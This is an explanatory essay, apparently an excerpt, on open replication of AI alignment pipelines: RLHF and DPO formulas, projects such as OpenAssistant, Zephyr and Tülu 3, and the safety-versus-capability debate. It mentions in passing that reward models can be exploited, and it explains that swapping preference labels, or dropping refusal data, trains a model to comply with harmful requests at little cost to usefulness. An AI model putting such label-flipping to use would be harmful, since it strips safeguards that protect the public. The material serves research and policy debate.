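# Does open replication of alignment pipelines advance safety or mostly spread capability?

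## What an alignment pipeline is and what it means to replicate one openly

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts text. An alignment pipeline is the further training steps, with their data and code, that make the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their pipelines in private before they sell access to an assistant. Since 2022, volunteers, universities, nonprofits and some firms have rebuilt the same steps in public and released the resulting code, training data, instructions and finished models. People who work on AI safety disagree about the value of this open replication. Some think researchers outside the companies couldn't study safety training without it, while others think it mostly helps anyone with a raw model build a capable chat system. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training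 steps do and which of their products a developer releases.

### What a base model does with a question

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The result is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Because a base model is trained to continue text, it does not necessarily stop after giving a correct answer. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar year 2009.

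In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published similar cases from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story assignments. When they showed it some code and asked what a certain list was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Both replies make sense as continuations, since exercises tend to come in sets. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. It also did better when the prompt opened with a few worked examples. So GPT-3 had some ability to follow instructions before any post-training, and how much post-training adds is a separate dispute.

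### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained in three steps. Early post-training elsewhere followed the same outline, according to *Tülu 3* (2024), a report by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues on an open pipeline from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Company pipelines have since become far more elaborate.

1. **Example answers.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Nearly nine in ten of those prompts came from the contractors themselves and the rest from customers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with responses.
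2. **A reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the team ended up with many more comparisons than prompts. On these it trained a separate network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is.
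3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answered some 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more probable. This step needed no new human labels.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of outputs. OpenAI could alternate between ranking and reinforcement learning, collecting new comparisons on the improved model each round.

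The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

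These figures measure how well a model did what OpenAI's customers asked, as judged by contractors OpenAI had recruited. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, judged it similarly, so the model had not simply learned the first group's tastes. But the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The tuned model at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, a loss the paper calls an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the last stage of training removed most of this loss.

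For anyone hoping to copy the procedure, the amount of computation it required was at least as interesting as the preference scores. Training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Fine-tuning it took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the computation used for the original training. A group that could never afford to train GPT-3 could plausibly afford these two steps if someone else supplied the base model.

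### From comparisons to a training signal

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. This is one reason to collect comparisons instead of more example answers. Another is that there is usually more than one correct way to word a tactful or harmless answer.

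To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the answer a person preferred and y⁻ for the one they rejected. The reward model's score for an answer y is r(x, y). The formula gives the probability that a person prefers y⁺:

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

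The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

Reward model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model implies a 73% chance that a person would prefer the same answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the implied chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would push the preferred answer's score up and the other's down more strongly. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result as 2 and 1, because only the difference between scores for answers to the same prompt matters.

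Reinforcement learning then looks for a language model whose answers score well. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and let π₀(y|x) be the same probability under the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. RLHF maximizes the average, over prompts and over the answers the model produces, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The second term penalizes drift, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If an answer earns a reward of 2 but is now 20 times more likely than at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the reward after the penalty is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

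The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, a model optimizing the score can exploit the reward model's weak spots instead of giving better answers. It can also end up producing only a handful of high-scoring replies.

RLHF is awkward to run. It keeps several networks going at once and needs a constant supply of newly generated answers. In 2023 a Stanford group found a way around most of this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective has the form

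π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model, only the probabilities that the two language models assign to the two answers:

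DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Take β = 0.1 again, and suppose the log-ratio is +3 for the preferred answer and −2 for the rejected one. The model now gives the preferred answer about 20 times its original probability and the rejected answer about a seventh of its original probability. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the model implies a 62% preference, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the implied preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

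Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore needs little more than a file of comparisons and the setup for ordinary fine-tuning. The Stanford group tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Ai2 later used a variant of it at 405 billion. When Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on their own data, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one. That is about fourteen times as much machine time, which can determine whether a university laboratory is able to run an experiment. PPO's scores were slightly lower, although the team had not tuned it and thought that more effort might have raised them.

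### Rewards that a program can check

The same Ai2 team also gave a name to the step that now often comes last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective, drift penalty included, but swaps the reward model for a checking program:

v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The team set α at 10 after pilot runs and never tuned it. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, each with a way to check the reply. For about 15,000 mathematics problems, the program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known solution. The other 15,000 or so prompts were instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Other researchers had already done something similar for mathematics alone, and the Ai2 team made it one stage in training a general assistant. Adding a reward model's scores to the check mostly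 introduced noise.

RLVR gives rewards without human judgment, so it suits mathematics and code far better than qualities such as tact. Current open pipelines typically run SFT, then preference training, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using that order for Ai2's later family of models. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the three stages took about 9 days, after 47 days of training the base model.

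### The same steps teach helpfulness and refusal

None of these formulas contains a term for harm. The symbol y⁺ stands for the answer that somebody marked as better, whatever their reasons. For example, a request for a convincing phishing email might have one reply that complies and one that declines. If the refusal is y⁺, the DPO loss trains the model to refuse such requests, but if the labels are swapped, the same code and settings train it to comply. In the worked example above, the swap changes the 0.5 to −0.5 and the loss to 0.97, and training then pushes the model in the opposite direction.

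When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first even when a request might be harmful, because the alternative raised design questions that they preferred to leave for later. The resulting model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but much more when instructed to be toxic. The team noted that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse, and warned that a model that follows intentions better is easier to misuse.

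Ai2's SFT collection held about 939,000 prompts, of which about 111,000 dealt with safety or with requests that a model should decline. When Lambert and colleagues retrained their 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. General knowledge went from 62.1 to 62.0 and grade-school mathematics from 76.2 to 76.9, and no other score moved by more than two points. The experiment covers one small model at one stage of training, and the model kept most of its safety score. But the result suggests that a builder can leave out much of the safety training with almost no loss of usefulness.

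Open replication is disputed because a public pipeline lets a researcher vary the refusal data and measure what changes, but also lets somebody else delete the refusal data and keep the rest.

### What a developer can release

"Releasing a pipeline" can mean several different things, and a developer can publish any one of them without the others.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it |
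|---|---|
| Method paper | Understand the procedure and build a version from scratch, with new code and new data |
| Training code | Run the steps without months of engineering, given data and a base model |
| Preference data | Train a reward model or run DPO directly; see what the labellers favoured; relabel the pairs |
| Reward model | Run reinforcement learning without collecting comparisons; study which answers score well and how a model might exploit the scores |
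| Full recipe: code, data and settings | Repeat the whole run, change one ingredient at a time, or apply it to a different base model |
| Weights: the trained model's parameters | Use the model at once on private hardware, inspect its internals and train it further |

In 2022 OpenAI published the InstructGPT method and some sample outputs but kept the models behind a paid service. For Tülu 3, Ai2 released everything listed in the table, along with a copy of the model after each stage.

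*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) gives a finer division of 17 components that a developer can release separately, and sorts models into three classes by how many of these are released under suitable licences. White, Osborne and colleagues object to calling a model "open source" when only its weights are available, and prefer "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, built its definition for AI from 11 of the framework's components, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

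The distinction between an open recipe and open weights matters most for the question of safety against capability. Anyone with the hardware can use open weights on the day of release. White and colleagues list among the distinctive properties of open weights that the developer can neither take them back nor monitor their use. To use a recipe, someone must also supply a base model and pay for the computation. Tülu 3, for instance, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, so it depended on an earlier release of weights by a company that kept its own training data private.

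But a recipe can be used on different base models. When Ai2 applied its SFT data to Qwen 2.5 7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the resulting model scored 49.4 on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 31.5 for the Llama model of similar size. A published recipe can therefore produce better models as base models improve, without further work from its developers.

Outsiders have used the fuller releases for research that final weights alone would not permit. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced the effect of post-training on three base models step by step, using the copies that Ai2 and the makers of Apertus, another fully open model, had saved after each stage. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting what a model was trained on, did its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with the Olmo 3 data, so it could record which prompts had actually influenced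 the reinforcement learning.

Released data also saves money. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the computing time for generating Olmo 3's machine-written training data at about 4.9 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from start to finish took roughly 1.4 million, though on different chips, so the comparison is loose.

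Even a very complete recipe can have gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of OLMo 2, Ai2's previous model family, using Ai2's public code and copying its reinforcement learning commands almost flag for flag. It could not repeat Ai2's own logged SFT run, because that run had started from a saved model that was never public. The code's default setting also averaged the loss over tokens, whereas Ai2's run had summed it. Lambert and colleagues had earlier found that this choice affects a model's scores.

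## What community replication projects built, at what cost and with what result

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, anyone who wanted to copy InstructGPT had little to work from besides OpenAI's paper. That month a new group called CarperAI released trlX, a code library for running RLHF. CarperAI described it as the first public implementation that could train models with billions of parameters. The group belonged to EleutherAI, a research collective that had already trained open base models. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, backed CarperAI.

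### The open InstructGPT that seems never to have appeared

A week after releasing the library, CarperAI announced a coalition to train and publish a large instruction-following model. Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository for AI models, would host the result. CarperAI wanted to widen access, since models behind a paid service were of limited use to academics, hobbyists and small companies. It also cited safety, saying that language models could spread misinformation and reinforce social biases, and that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks" while making models more useful. An analyst interviewed for TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* said that open projects of this kind need oversight to keep bad actors from misusing the models.

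Habib's *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* describes a plan for CarperAI to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. The model would use a "chinchilla-optimal" amount of text, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it would take nearly twice the computation that OpenAI spent on GPT-3. The coalition had therefore taken on the expensive base model as well as the much cheaper post-training.

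There is no sign that the large model was ever released. CarperAI's public planning repository for it, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms, was a short list of open questions about InstructGPT, such as why OpenAI had chosen 27.8 as a mixing coefficient. Its last change was on 8 November 2022. This is weak evidence, because the team may have worked elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters, and after that few groups had a reason to train their own.

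Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) released the library, *trlX*, and showed that it worked by repeating a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which RLHF taught a model to summarize Reddit posts. They fine-tuned models of several sizes on about 130,000 posts, trained a reward model on about 92,500 comparisons, and then ran PPO. Human annotators compared the summaries with those from the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. At 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, they preferred the PPO version more than 70% of the time, in line with the original work.

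Much of the engineering went into reducing the memory RLHF needs. PPO normally keeps three large models in memory: the one in training, a frozen copy for the drift penalty, and the reward model. Havrilla and colleagues found that they could freeze about half of a model's layers without lowering its final reward, so the model in training and its frozen copy could share those layers. They also supported low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained 0.03% as many parameters and cut memory use to a third. With both methods, a medium-sized model could go through RLHF on a single consumer graphics card.

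The team also tried an offline method, which learns from a fixed file of labelled answers instead of generating new ones, a slow step. With this method, fully training a 20-billion-parameter model on a dialogue task took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs, or about 83 GPU hours. Training with LoRA took 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7.5 GPU hours, and reached almost the same reward.

CarperAI had promoted RLHF partly as a safety technique, but the tests of trlX did not measure safety. The dialogue data came from Anthropic, which had collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Havrilla and colleagues trained and evaluated on the helpfulness comparisons. Their code would have run just as well on the harmlessness comparisons, and they released it with all their models, so others could do that experiment. CarperAI itself, though, demonstrated only a cheaper way to make models produce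 answers that people like.

### Assistants built from ChatGPT's answers

Once LLaMA was available, the fastest way to build an assistant was to skip human feedback. In March 2023 a Stanford group led by Rohan Taori released Alpaca to give academics an instruction-following model they could study. The group started with 175 human-written tasks and prompted text-davinci-003, a descendant of InstructGPT, to write similar tasks and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. When five of the group's students compared the two models' answers blind, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

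This is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It reproduced the surface behaviour of OpenAI's model for under $600 because OpenAI had already paid for the human labour. However, the evaluation was small, and Alpaca's own developers did the judging. Alpaca had no preference training and no separate safety stage, so any tendency to refuse came from incidental refusals in OpenAI's answers. The developers put a content filter on their public demo. They soon took the demo offline, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, but left the data and training code available.

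Vicuna followed within weeks. Its developers, mostly students at Berkeley and other American universities, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing website. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. The developers used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was about 90% of ChatGPT's. They called this evaluation non-scientific, and a language model's grade is a loose measure of whether an answer is right. They released the code and the model but kept the conversations private. They also warned that they had not optimized Vicuna enough to guarantee its safety.

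Neither project had used RLHF. CarperAI and Stability AI added it in April 2023 with StableVicuna, which Stability AI promoted as the first large open-source chatbot trained that way. Its components show how much the open projects depended on each other and on the companies. StableVicuna started from Vicuna, and therefore relied on LLaMA and ChatGPT. The team ran another round of SFT on the Alpaca data, another 437,605 prompts and responses generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and conversations that volunteers had written for the OpenAssistant project. It then trained a reward model on three sets of preferences and ran PPO with trlX.

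StableVicuna's reward model was trained on roughly 517,000 preference examples. About 161,000 came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, so this reward model, unlike the one in the trlX tests, learned something about harmful answers. Most of the rest recorded people's preferences among replies to questions on subjects from cooking to philosophy. The examples Stability AI chose to demonstrate StableVicuna were basic mathematics, code and grammar. Stability AI could publish only the differences between its parameters and Meta's, so users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA.

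### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant instead tried to replace the paid contractors with volunteers. It began around the turn of 2023 under LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets, and aimed to produce a free alternative to ChatGPT. Its main product was a set of human-written conversations. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, compared with the about 40 contractors OpenAI had hired for InstructGPT. The volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The messages form more than 10,000 complete conversation trees, in which a prompt branches into several alternative replies and each reply can branch again.

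The volunteers used a website to write messages as either the user or the assistant, label other people's messages, and rank alternative replies. Because rankers often disagreed, the project combined their rankings using ranked pairs, a method from election theory. It compares replies two at a time, accepts the most lopsided results first, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, all three put A and B above C, and A beats B by two votes to one. These results don't conflict, so the final order is A, B, C.

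The project's written rules said that assistant replies could not encourage violence or help a user who seemed likely to self-harm do so, and that they had to warn about the dangers of relying on a chatbot for medicine, law or chemistry. Rankers were told to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to mark down replies without adequate warnings. The project also banned people who pasted answers from ChatGPT, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model".

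Volunteers playing the user were told to avoid requests that an assistant could only refuse. This presumably kept a lot of unpleasant material out of a public dataset. But a model learns to refuse from examples of refusal, and the rule discouraged volunteers from writing prompts that would lead to them. Ai2 later deliberately included requests that the model should refuse in the training data for Tülu 3.

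Moderators removed messages that broke the rules, along with all the replies beneath them. The team checked this work by running an automatic toxicity detector over 74,781 messages. Deleted messages averaged 1.39% for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.18% for those kept, and scored higher in every other category. Even the deleted messages scored low on average, since moderators also removed text for bad grammar or factual mistakes.

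The contributors were a narrow group for a project meant to represent the public. Of 270 survey respondents, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The team recruited them through its Discord server, which probably favoured the most active members, so the figures may not describe all 13,500 volunteers. But the most active members also wrote and rated the most messages, so the resulting preferences lean towards the tastes of a fairly small group of young men. This is a problem for aligning an assistant with people in general. Among respondents, 81% strongly agreed that they were glad to have contributed, and about 40% had never worked on an open community project before.

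The first release, on 15 April 2023, included the dataset, a reward model and assistants built on two base models, Pythia 12B and LLaMA 30B, according to Stanley (2023), a contributor. The Pythia version's licence allowed commercial use. Stanley also mentions blade2blade, a side project on safety techniques that the team planned to connect to its chat interface but had not yet connected at the time of the release.

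In a comparison reported in a draft paper that accompanied the release, people preferred answers from the Pythia-based OpenAssistant model 48.3% of the time and answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, 51.7% of the time. The team later dropped this result from its summary of the work and claimed only that its models consistently improved on their base models.

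The reason is probably that the comparison didn't hold up well. As heise online's *OpenAssistant* explained soon after the release, OpenAssistant refused fewer requests than ChatGPT, and a judge will usually prefer some answer to a refusal. A few prompts on which OpenAssistant did unusually well also pulled the figure up, and without them it fell to about 40%. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who founded the teaching organization fast.ai, was among those who criticized the claim publicly. So part of the apparent parity in quality was actually a difference in safety behavior. Forty percent would still have been a strong result for volunteers, but later tests put the gap in a different light:

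| Model | Elo rating from comparing answers | OpenAI's general test suite | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1110 | 87% | 72% |
| OpenAssistant, Pythia 12B, SFT | 997 | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAssistant, Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked replies | 1192 | 26% | 9% |
| OpenAssistant, LLaMA 30B, SFT | 979 | 52% | 20% |
| OpenAssistant, LLaMA 30B, SFT and RLHF | 1068 | 51% | 15% |

Under the Elo system, borrowed from chess, a model gains points when a judge prefers its answer to a rival's. The assistant built on Falcon, an open base model from Abu Dhabi, had a higher rating than GPT-3.5 Turbo but solved only 9% of the coding problems. Good conversation data had made it pleasant to talk to without making it a competent programmer. RLHF similarly raised the LLaMA version's rating by 89 points but lowered its coding score.

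The OpenAssistant team was disappointed with RLHF, which hadn't given the large, uniform gains that OpenAI reported. It suspected the reward model, because OpenAI had trained its own on rankings of answers from the model it was about to improve, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by people. A reward model trained on human writing may be bad at detecting a language model's mistakes. This finding was useful to anyone copying the procedure, although the team didn't test its explanation. It recommended its models for academic research only, because they might behave unsafely.

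OpenAssistant closed in October 2023. According to Willison, in *open assistant*, the project's founder, Yannic Kilcher, considered it a success because other teams were using the dataset, but said it could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderation. Volunteers had supplied the text unpaid, but the project couldn't sustain the work of checking it.

### Zephyr and preference training without people

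Hugging Face did preference training without any human labelling of its own. It maintained TRL, an older library than trlX. Havrilla and colleagues say TRL began as a small reimplementation of an early OpenAI paper on training a model to write text with a chosen sentiment. By late 2023 TRL supported DPO, and the company used it to train Zephyr, a chat model built on a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

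Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues set out the recipe in *Zephyr* (2023). They first fine-tuned the base model on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. For the preference stage, they used a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, scored by GPT-4. They took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, then ran DPO on these pairs. Each stage took a few hours on 16 GPUs.

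On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had ten times as many parameters and had gone through RLHF with human labels, scored 6.86. GPT-4 also helped produce Zephyr's training data, which may well have raised its score. But Zephyr's method cost far less than Meta's, and within months DPO on machine-scored answers was the standard open method. Hugging Face published its scripts and settings as the Alignment Handbook so others could run the same two stages on a base model of their choice.

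Despite the handbook's name, the project hardly addressed safety. "Alignment" here meant getting a model to give the kind of answer that users like. Tunstall and colleagues stated that they had not considered whether the model would produce harmful outputs or give illegal advice. On Zephyr's download page, Hugging Face said it had removed some of the alignment built into the datasets because this raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. The company warned that Zephyr was likely to produce problematic text when asked.

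### Tülu 3 and the full recipe

Ai2's Tülu 3, from November 2024, was a much larger effort with a serious safety component. Lambert and colleagues wanted to match the post-training that companies do privately, and to publish all of it. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Since Meta had also released its own assistants built on the same base models, they could compare an open pipeline with a company's private one. Here are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version:

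| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

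DPO brought most of the improvement after SFT. RLVR then added a few points on grade-school mathematics and following precise instructions, the kinds of task its checking programs covered. Across all the tests, the finished model averaged 64.8 and Meta's assistant 62.2. So by late 2024 Ai2, a nonprofit, had published a recipe that slightly outperformed Meta's private post-training, at least for a small model and on tests Ai2 had chosen.

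The safety scores, by contrast, fell by almost eight points over the two stages after SFT. They had started high because about 12% of the SFT prompts dealt with safety or refusal. One likely cause of the fall is that Ai2 had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the answers in its preference data for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. The average safety score is hard to interpret, though, because a model can lose points by refusing too little or too much. Some of the six tests check whether it refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to get around its refusals, while another checks whether it answers harmless questions that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. Tülu 3 still finished about ten points above Meta's assistant, so an open pipeline doesn't have to be weak on safety.

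The final training runs were cheap by company standards. SFT took six hours on 32 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that is about $400 and $6,400. These sums exclude failed experiments, data generation and the salaries of a professional research team, which must have cost far more, though someone who reuses the recipe avoids most of that expense.

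### Olmo 3 and the cost of an open base model

Tülu 3 depended on Meta for its base models, but Ai2 trains its own for the Olmo family and releases their training text. Olmo 3, released in November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, came with data, code and saved copies of the model from every stage. Ettinger and colleagues described the larger reasoning model as the strongest fully open one at the time. It performed nearly as well as Qwen 3 32B, a comparable open-weight model from Alibaba, after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

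At $2 per GPU hour, the full run for the larger Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.8 million, several thousand times what Alpaca cost. Post-training had also become a larger part of the work, because reasoning models need long reinforcement learning runs.

Even this pipeline relied on a company's models. For the preference stage, Ai2 took the preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, on the theory that a model learns more from a consistent gap in quality than from the absolute quality of either answer. This makes comparisons cheap to produce because nobody has to label them. It also means the larger Qwen model's habits, including when it refuses, had some influence on which answers Olmo 3 learned to prefer. But Ai2 also included separate safety data, with examples of harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks.

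### How open the open projects were

Olmo 3 is unusual in publishing so much. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) surveyed the first wave of supposedly open alternatives to ChatGPT and checked which components each had released, from the training data and code to the licence and documentation. Many of the projects had inherited data of unclear origin and legality. Few shared their instruction-tuning data, and careful scientific documentation was very rare. The missing instruction data was a particular problem for safety research, because developers use that data to show a model what to refuse. OpenAssistant had published its instruction data, while projects like Vicuna had released the trained model without it.

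The same researchers' checklist grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses both current and older models. Its criteria include whether a developer provides a standardized description of the model and a datasheet for the data, and whether approved open-source licences cover everything, including the data sources and pipeline code. The index's entry for StableVicuna shows how building on another developer's model can limit openness. CarperAI built StableVicuna on LLaMA, and Meta had described the sources of LLaMA's training text but had not released the text. CarperAI therefore could not have made its chatbot fully open even if it had published all its own work.

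Open projects felt some urgency to keep up with the companies. *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, a 2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, warned that closed models could take the whole market while the best open ones still carried Meta's non-commercial licence. It listed OpenAssistant, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and CarperAI as groups that might close the gap. Safety was secondary to keeping up. The post recommended trying an early OpenAssistant model and noted in passing that it had no safety tuning or filters.

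Lambert's textbook describes how open recipes surged and then fell behind. Alpaca, Vicuna and similar models arrived within weeks of each other in early 2023. Progress then slowed because many people doubted that small groups needed RLHF or could get it to work. DPO appeared in May, but the first really successful open models to use it came only in the autumn, partly because it needs a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) than people were used to. After Zephyr, companies moved on to longer pipelines with many rounds of training and far more data, which the open recipes didn't match. When Ai2 released Tülu 3, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had publicly available post-training data.

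Reinforcement learning tools have advanced well beyond what trlX offered in 2022. Lambert's bibliography now includes systems such as AReaL and HybridFlow, which make large training runs more efficient, and INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained on computers around the world.

Developers, however, have become less transparent about their data, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, models with only open weights overtook fully open-source models for the first time. Google, Meta and OpenAI, the American companies that once dominated, had lost much of their share to independent developers, community groups and, most recently, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since an automated system may fetch the same model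 thousands of times and a popular service may fetch it once. But a large share of the people who now build on open models work from finished weights, without the data that would show them how a developer trained the model to refuse.

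## The three main views and what each assumes

Many people gave safety as a reason for building open pipelines, and many others gave it as a reason to stop. Others think there is no general answer, because releasing a set of refusal examples has different effects from releasing a complete recipe, and both matter more when the base model is strong. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and the argument began before open pipelines existed.

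### Open pipelines as safety infrastructure

EleutherAI, the collective from which CarperAI later grew, made most of this case in 2021 while it was trying to copy GPT-3. Its models had no post-training, but defenders of open pipelines still reason in much the same way. In a blog post on why it would release a large language model, EleutherAI argued roughly as follows:

1. Some important safety research needs the model itself and not just its answers. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the clearest case.
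2. Models of GPT-3's size are safe enough to study. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. Later models might, so researchers should do the work before those arrive.
3. Withholding a model doesn't keep it from the most dangerous people. OpenAI itself expected a lead of six months at best over anyone copying its work, and at least six similar projects were already public knowledge.
4. Release therefore mostly helps researchers without much money, and does more good than harm.

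The third step depends on a guess about who would do the damage. EleutherAI thought that the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably cause more than 99% of it, and that these actors could pay to build a model anyway. It also thought that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed how simple the method was. EleutherAI had not measured either figure. Its reasoning is plausible for a hostile government but less so for fraud, where much of the harm could come from people who would never train a model but would download one.

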